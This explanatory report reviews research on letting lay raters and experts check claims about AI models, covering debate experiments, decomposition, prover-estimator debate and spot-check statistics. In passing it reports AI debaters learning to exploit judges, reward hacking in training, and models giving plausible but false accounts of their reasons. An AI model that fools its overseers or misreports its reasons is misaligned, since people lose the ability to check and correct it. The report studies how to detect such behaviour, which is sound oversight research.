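|---|---|---|
| This feature responds to flattery | Passages that activate it strongly, weakly and not at all, in random order | Which passages activated it |
| Switching the feature off makes the model flatter less | Pairs of answers, one with the feature on and one with it off | Which answer is which, and the expected result |
| A user's remark changed the model's recommendation | Recommendations from many runs with and without the remark | The model's own account of its reasons |

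As in the lizard check, the rater judges only visible content and a computer does the comparison. A program should select the examples by a rule the team sets in advance, because an assistant that chose them could pick only the ones that support its label.

Some interpretability tool outputs look like evidence but are closer to reasoning. For example, a natural language autoencoder might output "the model is trying to please the user", which is an interpretation of the activations that a lay rater can't check. Lay raters also can't check a heatmap of the words that supposedly drove an answer because, unlike the Siemens workers, they have nothing to compare it with.

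None of these experiments on assistance used claims about model internals, so a team should first test its display on claims that an engineer has already settled, and include deliberately wrong advice with some of them. If raters do no better with the display than without it, the team should drop it, even if raters say it helped.

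## Letting two models argue before a lay judge

A rater who gets help from one model may never learn what that model left out. In a debate, a second model has a reason to point it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It has four steps:

1. Two models see the question, and each states an answer.
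2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. That model wins, and the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One model recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person then has to judge one point about passports instead of comparing every possible destination.

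The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A model defending a false answer has to keep all its statements consistent, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the opponent usually finds one, a model wins more often by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test, since it could hold for some questions and not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" also describes an ideal case mathematically, in which the judge is a fast computer program, H, that checks short arguments about a question q. With one model and no opponent, a claim passes if the judge accepts some argument x, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent, it passes only if there is some argument x that the judge accepts whatever the reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough rounds, perfect debaters can lead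 this judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. Real debaters and lay judges make mistakes, so the result doesn't show that debate works with people.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a small AI judge that saw only six pixels of each. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, and debate needs evidence of this kind. The researchers point out that two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

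### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early tests of debate in 2022 with people as both debaters and judges, using the QuALITY reading questions from the sandwiching experiment. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made the judges significantly more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the right answer to a question about it, and the other for a wrong answer. Software highlighted word-for-word quotations, so the judge knew those lines were genuine. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which one person argued for an answer that was right half the time.

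| Who argued | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people did the arguing, debate's advantage over consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates revealed 3.5 percent of the story and consultancies 5.8 percent, so reading more of it doesn't explain why judges did better in debates.

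GPT-4 quoted less and often repeated itself. In consultancy, it argued so badly for wrong answers that it fooled judges only 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants arguing for wrong answers. Consultancy may therefore look safe with a weak model but become riskier as models get better at arguing.

The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, so they weren't typical lay raters. Even so, in a quarter of the debates they judged incorrectly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46 percent of the incorrectly judged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

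Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid a story from the judges, and used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent with neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, suggests that hiding the story from the judge matters a great deal. It used AI judges and added tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

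Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time, while a real assistant might be right far more often. A team deciding whether to use debate should therefore compare it with the help its raters would otherwise get, such as verified quotations.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because many people have firm views on it. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims with known answers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them.

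Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy in consultancy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Consultancy lowered accuracy most when the model argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one. Only 49 percent of those judges kept the right answer.

Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained about 7 points from debate. But sceptics also gained 5 points from consultancy, so debate's final lead over consultancy in that group was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Among people with mainstream views, the lead was 15.2 points.

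Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, and the consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering "50 percent".

### When about half the judges start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics that most people know little about. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, and the judges weren't allowed to look anything up. This setup is closer to what a lay rater would face with a technical claim about a model.

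The researchers recruited people through Prolific and kept 507 across five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten topics in science and technology, but no specialists checked the pairs. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

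Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between the specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

The researchers wanted about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief. The split was already fairly even, and where it wasn't, they removed responses at random from the larger group.

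| Method and judge's general belief | Judges | % correct before | % correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Consultancy, right belief | 48 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

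The debates corrected more people than they misled, but they didn't make the judges reliable. The 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so it includes the rate expected from guessing. People who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right.

The overall scores also depend on the mix of judges. If 80 percent had started with the right general belief, and the results within each belief group had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen from 53 to 65 percent. The mix also complicates the comparison with consultancy, because the consultancy group had fewer people with the wrong belief and started 10 points higher. The final scores of the debate and consultancy groups are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

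In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the original question before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, partly because these judges scored about the same on the new question as other judges had on the debated one. But the reported p-value for beating chance is 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, and the interval on the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit carries over.

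Judges were somewhat more accurate when they were confident after a debate. In a pooled sample, 61.3 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0 percent of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. If a pilot shows the same pattern on a team's own claims, the team could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to specialists.

### Juries of three

Carro and colleagues got their highest score for human judges, 65.3 percent, by combining the votes of people who never met. They grouped 216 people into 72 sets of three, matching people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the votes of confident members. The same method was right 45.8 percent of the time when applied to votes from before the debate. A simple majority vote after the debate was right 62.5 percent of the time, so weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups.

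Ordinary averaging would produce most of this advantage over single judges. Across the experiments that supplied the jurors, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. The majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63 percent of the time. When most members of a jury began with the wrong general belief, the weighted vote was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the other juries.

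Discussing the debate after reading it didn't make groups more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### What AI judges show about weak judges

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate. Panels of AI judges mostly did no better than single judges, but discussion among seven judges built from different models and personas raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

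*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard the critic than when it heard only the model that wrote the solution. The critic made no difference in the other two.

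The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so further rounds may not be worth running. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update with maths problems, reports gains only for judges above a certain ability level.

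Lay raters could fall below that level on technical claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by David Rein in which people with no coding experience judged AI debates about code, with mostly negative results. A pilot should therefore test whether the critic outperforms the raters on questions with known answers, and whether the raters can check its arguments.

### Training models to debate

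Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training the debaters made an AI judge more accurate on reading questions.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can keep a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and then mostly held steady. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

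However, the critic could learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also warn that debate may work less well on questions without definite answers.

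A judge's random mistakes don't reliably favour either debater, but training can teach a model to exploit mistakes the judge makes consistently. Human judges make consistent mistakes too. In Michael and colleagues' study, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition in 29 percent of the debates that judges got wrong. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

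But lay people may share intuitions about minds, such as assuming that a model that writes "let me check" is really checking, and a debater could win over a whole jury by appealing to one of them. None of the human studies here used debaters trained at length against lay judges, so their results could be too optimistic for models with that training.

### Can a debate settle a claim about a model's internals?

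None of these experiments asked judges about a model's internals or the causes of its behaviour, and no published debate study appears to have done so. *Latent Debate* (2025) has a similar name, but it interprets how a single model reached an answer by treating signals inside the model as arguments for and against that answer.

A quotation can settle a dispute about a story because the judge can read it. Activations are numbers, so the judge needs a trusted instrument to interpret them. Suppose one debater cites a probe reading as evidence that a model settled on its answer early, and the other replies that the probe only picked up the next word, as one did in Han and colleagues' experiment. A lay judge can't tell who is right unless someone has already tested the probe on similar cases.

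The debaters also need information the judge doesn't have. In the story experiments, they had read the story. Models may have no such advantage when they argue about their own reasons. Hao and colleagues' models often gave respectable but false reasons for leaving Einstein off a list. Two such models could debate their reasons fluently even if neither had accurate information about them.

| Kind of claim | What a debater could show | Could a lay judge decide? |
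|---|---|---|
| Visible content | Lines from a transcript, which a program has checked | Yes |
| Disposition | An input on which the model behaves differently, which an engineer has run | Yes, for claims with "always" or "never" |
| Cause | The result of an experiment that an independent engineer has run | Only if the experiment tests the claim |
| Experience | Nothing that both sides would have to accept | No |

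Debate works best for claims that a model never does something. If one debater argues that a shopping assistant never reveals a customer's address, its opponent can refute the claim with a single input that makes the assistant reveal one. An engineer runs that input, and the judge reads the reply. If the opponent finds no such input, the claim is still unproven, because a better search might find one. Testing a claim that the assistant "usually" protects addresses requires a count over many runs.

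For a causal claim, the debate should lead to an experiment. In the laptop example, one debater could argue that the assistant recommended laptop B because the customer travels, and the other that it did so because of the price. Before anyone runs the model, each debater predicts how often it will recommend B without the remark about travel. If the rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, the judge can see which prediction was closer. The debater who lost could still ask for a control. The debaters can suggest useful tests, but an independent engineer has to run them and report every result, including those neither side wants to cite.

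### Setting up a trial

A team that wants to try debate should start with causal claims that an engineer has already tested. It should assign the right answer to each debater equally often and vary who speaks first. Both debaters submit their statements at the same time, with a word limit, and can cite only evidence that a program or an engineer has checked. Judges record their view before the debate, read every round and vote without seeing one another's answers. The team should also measure over-reliance and watch for arguments whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

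The trial needs a second group of judges who see the same evidence without the arguments. If they do just as well, the team can leave out the debate. If one group is right 60 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, the team needs about 350 judgments per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At about 11 minutes each, the length of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the debate group's judgments would take roughly 65 hours. Using three judges per claim would take more than half an hour of their combined time, so debate makes more sense for a few important disputes than for thousands of feature labels.

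## Breaking a claim into checks that lay raters can do

Decomposition gives each rater only one piece of an argument, such as a single statement and the quotations that support it, whereas a debate judge reads the whole exchange. A group of raters may then be able to check a claim that is too long or too technical for any one of them. But someone still has to check that the pieces together establish the claim.

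### Answering a hard question through easier ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed using decomposition to train models on tasks that no person could judge directly, such as designing a transit system. Their method, iterated amplification, has four steps:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
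2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with the improved model.

At first the model gives useless answers, so it can learn only what the person could have answered alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. The person never needs to see all the material at once, because a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document can be split into many questions about a few pages each.

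Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split every question in place of a person, so the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up real questions.

### One step per judge

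The research non-profit Ought tested decomposition with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

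Each judge saw one step without the rest of the argument. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, each split into about four steps. Judges who saw only the main claim couldn't tell true from false. The step-by-step method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones.

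That result depends on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. A step passed if its lowest estimate, or close to it, was above 23 percent. Under a rule that used the median estimate and a pass mark of 75 percent, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true, compared with 91 percent under the rule Ought chose. The choice of rule mattered this much because judges gave very different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

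A rater looking at one piece of a claim can fail to notice that evidence is missing. This happened with eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted under a third choice of settings. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to point out the gap.

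Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The evidence for that reading was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression.

Ought suggested letting the opposing expert explain an objection in words but had not tested this. Its own staff wrote the claims and arguments. The claims also stayed close to the text of the reviews, so arguments that need longer chains of inference could be even harder to check.

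### When nobody can find the flaw

In Ought's experiment, someone who had read the review could at least see what was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder problem, the obfuscated argument, which they had seen when people debated physics questions. Every step of such an argument looks sound and the conclusion is false, but even experts can't find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into smaller claims that there are none in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. At least one of these claims is false, but finding a false one would mean factoring the number. This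 is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. If the opponent challenges one range, the debater splits that range too.

The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so a lay judge has little basis for telling which debater is right.

This problem remains even when raters are careful. If one step in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, each step has a 99 percent chance of being true. Every rater would be right to call their step very likely true, so a rule that accepts the argument when all the steps look likely would wrongly accept it. The same could happen with a long AI-written report about a model's internals.

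### Making the arguer find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to change which side has to locate the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, two models have different jobs:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
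4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If one of 100 subclaims is false, the estimator can give each a 99 percent chance of being true. If the prover doesn't know which is false either, it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore earns almost no points from an obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

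The most important assumption behind the mathematical guarantee is that the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. A long proof usually isn't stable, because one wrong step can invalidate it. The guarantee also assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and that the person's final judgment is correct.

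An honest prover loses when its only argument is unstable, so the method would reject some true claims. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it could make the method useless for many technical questions. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so it allows errors on individual ones. A later version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The paper contains no experiments, so it remains open whether models trained this way would behave as the theory predicts.

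### When a spot check is enough

A later protocol offers a guarantee for each question, though it keeps the stability requirement. The opponent can either pick a subclaim to examine or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the arguer loses. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the protocol with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it.

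Suppose a model labels 66 of 99 papers as supporting the claim. If fewer than half of the 99 really do, at least 17 of those 66 labels are wrong. A random check of one of the 66 papers would then have about a one in four chance of finding an error, and ten random checks would miss every error only about 5 percent of the time. If the model labels 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so someone would have to check all 50.

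Spot checks can also work without an opposing model. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that one untrusted model can be enough if a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion. They suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people, could make some tasks less sensitive to such errors.

Before sampling the pieces of an argument, a team should work out how many would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If one is enough, raters need to check every piece.

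### Allowing for mistakes by the person checking

These proofs treat human judgments as the standard of correctness. Zhang and colleagues propose a setup in which a powerful language model, the prover, defends a fixed claim, and a person, who can make mistakes, checks details of the claim one at a time.

The running example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping, and picks conditions at random to check. For each one, the model points to the relevant entries and the organiser compares them with the original records.

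The method needs two bounds. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes one check in practice:

b = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*b*. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5 percent, the score must reach 20. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

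If the bounds are right, a false claim has at most a δ chance of being accepted, whatever the model says. A true claim is harder to protect from rejection, because each extra check gives the model another chance to answer badly and the person another chance to make a mistake. In one numerical example, a correctly performed check passes a false claim at most 20 percent of the time, and the person makes a mistake on 1.5 to 2.5 percent of checks. A review of 2 to 11 checks then accepts at most 10 percent of false claims and rejects at most 20 percent of true ones. A shorter review would accept too many false claims, and the bounds don't rule out that a longer one would reject too many true ones.

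Some claims can't be verified with any workable number of checks. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a random check may have only a 1 percent chance of finding a conflict. If the organiser performs 90 percent of checks correctly, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passes, and the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule survives that many checks is close to zero. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up whatever looks suspicious, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663, because only the random checks count towards the guarantee.

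Smaller checks can still beat a single large one. In an example about multiplying large tables of numbers, one complete check would let a false result through up to 6.2 percent of the time, because the person might carry it out wrongly. Five easier checks, each of which catches a false result at least half the time when done properly, would lower that maximum to 3.3 percent. A true result would pass at least 91 percent of the time. These figures depend on how reliable people are, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

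Their simulations used language models instead of people. One model defended its answers to exam questions and another checked them, without the fixed checks or acceptance threshold that the theory requires. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 percent of another Claude model's wrong first answers without revision, and 67 percent of its right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones. A checker that can't follow the subject may therefore be no use for filtering out wrong answers, but the simulations can't show how often this would happen with people.

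### Worked example: one fault among twenty parts

Suppose an argument has 20 parts and fails if any one of them is wrong. Raters check parts at random, and the same part can come up more than once. If one part is faulty, each check has a 95 percent chance of landing on a sound part, so 20 checks will miss the fault 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), and 60 checks will miss it 5 percent of the time. These figures assume that a rater who checks the faulty part always recognises the fault.

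Raters also sometimes reject a sound part. If they do so 2 percent of the time and one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument, a correct argument has only a 30 percent chance (0.98⁶⁰) of passing 60 checks. The last column of the table shows what happens if a second rater rechecks each rejected part and the argument is rejected only when both raters reject the same part.

| Number of checks | Fault escapes | Correct argument survives, one failure rejects | Correct argument survives, two raters must agree |
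|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 13% | 45% | 98% |
| 60 | 5% | 30% | 98% |
| 90 | 1% | 16% | 96% |

The second opinion adds little work. In 60 checks of a correct argument, raters wrongly fail a part 1.2 times on average, so the team needs about one extra check. This greatly reduces wrong failures, because two independent raters both fail a sound part only 0.04 percent of the time.

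Repeating a check helps much less when raters tend to make the same mistakes. If the second rater repeats the first rater's mistake half the time, perhaps because the wording is confusing, a correct argument passes all 60 checks only 55 percent of the time. The team should then rewrite the item.

Repetition also lets a few more real faults through. If raters recognise a fault 90 percent of the time, it gets through 60 single checks 6 percent of the time, and 8 percent when a second rater has to agree. The team should fix the number of repeats in advance. If it kept asking until somebody passed the part, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of the first five raters would pass a faulty part.

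With only 20 parts, checking each part once is better than checking at random, because it takes just 20 checks and can't skip the fault. Random sampling makes sense for long lists, but only if a false claim would contain many faults. If one of 1,000 parts is faulty, 60 random checks miss it 94 percent of the time. If 100 are faulty, the same number of checks misses them all about 0.2 percent of the time.

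### Worked example: a feature for deception

Suppose an AI-written report on a language model includes the claim that "this feature represents deception and drives the model's lies". A lay rater can't judge the claim as a whole, but lay people can do much of the testing.

The team first replaces "lies" with "contradicts information in the model's instructions," which is something raters can see. It then splits the claim into five links.

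| Who | Task | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | Mark which of 400 passages contain deception, without seeing the feature's activity | Whether other kinds of text would give the same result |
| Computer | Calculate how well the marks match the feature's activity | Whether the feature stands for something that often accompanies deception |
| Engineer | Run the model with the feature on, with it off, and with an unrelated feature off | Whether switching it off disturbs other processing |
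| Lay raters | Compare each answer with the instructions and mark contradictions, without knowing which version produced it | Mistakes that the raters share |
| Expert | Look for rival explanations and request tests of them | Explanations that nobody has thought of |

The engineer randomly assigns 300 prompts to each of the three versions. Raters find contradictions in 120 answers with the feature on, 75 with it off, and 117 with the unrelated feature off. Switching off the first feature lowers the rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. Switching off the unrelated feature makes little difference, so the drop probably isn't a general effect of altering the model.

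The feature seems to influence these statements, but "drives the model's lies" is too strong, since more than 60 percent of the contradictions remain when it is switched off. A more accurate claim would be that switching the feature off removes over a third of the contradictions on prompts like these.

There is also a gap between the two halves of the claim. The 400 passages might mostly describe people deceiving one another in stories and news reports, while the engineer's test concerns the model's own statements. The feature could respond to descriptions of deception but affect the model's answers for another reason, such as making the model more willing to play a role. Every rater could do their part correctly without anyone noticing the gap, much as Ought's judges missed the one in the argument about the banned film.

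To narrow the gap, the computer can also record the feature's activity while the model writes its answers and compare it with the contradictions that raters found. If the feature is no more active during false statements than during true ones, its name in the report is probably wrong.

The claim depends on all five of its links. Even if each link has a 90 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. The team therefore can't check a random sample of links and trust the rest.

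Sampling does work within the first link, because a few wrong marks among 400 passages would hardly change how well the marks match the feature's activity. A second group of raters could recheck 30 passages chosen at random. If 10 percent of the marks are wrong, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The team should report the result for each link and what remains unchecked, because a single verdict of "verified" would hide the gaps. At least one person also needs to read the original claim and all the results, then decide whether the results together support the claim. For this claim, that person should be the expert, because spotting a missing link requires knowing what else could have produced the same results.

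## When the judgment needs an expert

In the deception example, the expert's job was to think of explanations that nobody had tested. Anthropic's researchers had to do this when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English sentences, on the conversation. Its sentences mentioned the language well before the model wrote any Russian.

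A lay rater could confirm both facts, but not decide what to try next. The researchers replaced the vodka in the message with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. To check whether the tool just mentioned foreign languages a lot, they counted its mentions of other languages in five conversations where the model had switched language, and found almost none. They then suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with answers still in the original language. Retraining the model without those examples would test the explanation more directly.

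Experts also need to know where in a model to look. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of a model revealed an aim that researchers had planted in the model. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them.

A tool can also have a blind spot that its output doesn't reveal. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle often missed the fixation of the model it was built from but detected the other model's fixation. Someone who didn't know this could take "nothing unusual found" as evidence that the model had no fixation.

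Audits for hidden aims are harder still, because at the start there is no specific claim to split into checks.

### When experts are reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that it should be trusted only when the environment contains regularities people can learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions in 1992. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) summarise his view that experts do best when a problem breaks into parts, has verifiable standards and gives regular feedback.

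These conditions can easily be applied too generously. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment may meet them, but Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among the experts who performed poorly. Goldfarb's team works at Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgment, so they have an interest in reading the conditions generously.

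Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He was often right because his unwashed hands infected the patients. An interpretability researcher who tests a feature's label only on the examples that activate it most strongly can be misled in a similar way, because those examples will usually seem to confirm the label.

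Interpretability research meets the conditions for some tasks and not others:

| Expert's task | When the expert learns the answer | Are the conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether switching off a component changes an answer | Within minutes, by running the model | Yes, after enough practice on similar models |
| Say what a component represents | Gradually, from tests on new inputs | Partly |
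| Find an aim that someone planted | When the builder reveals it | Partly, because few people have practised |
| Find an aim that arose by accident | Perhaps never, if the expert misses it | No |
| Choose the more promising research project | After months, and only if someone runs both | Mostly no |

New models arrive every few months, and a rule of thumb learned on one may fail on the next. Ten years of experience is therefore less useful here than in a field whose subject stays the same.

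Written criteria can help. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a long line of research, starting with Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple mechanical rules often did better than clinicians' unstructured judgment. For a claim about a feature, the criteria might require a test on a second dataset, a control intervention and a list of rival explanations.

### How well specialists do

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 data scientists using two popular tools for explaining a model's predictions, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often give conflicting explanations, and that practitioners tend to choose between them using improvised rules. Both studies concern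 older tools and general practitioners, who may know much less about a method's limits than the people who developed it. But a job in machine learning is clearly not enough to make someone an expert judge, and familiarity with AI didn't help Levy and colleagues' readers either.

In the more recent *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals that a Claude model had written. Judging a proposal is a different task from judging a claim about a model, but it draws on some of the same knowledge, such as whether a technique is likely to work on new cases.

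Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49 percent, so discussion alone didn't help. When a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after. These figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could be chance.

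For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77 percent of the time. That figure would be too high for proposals in general, because the selected pairs are fairly clear cases. It also measures only agreement between researchers, since the answer key is a researcher's opinion and not the outcome of a project.

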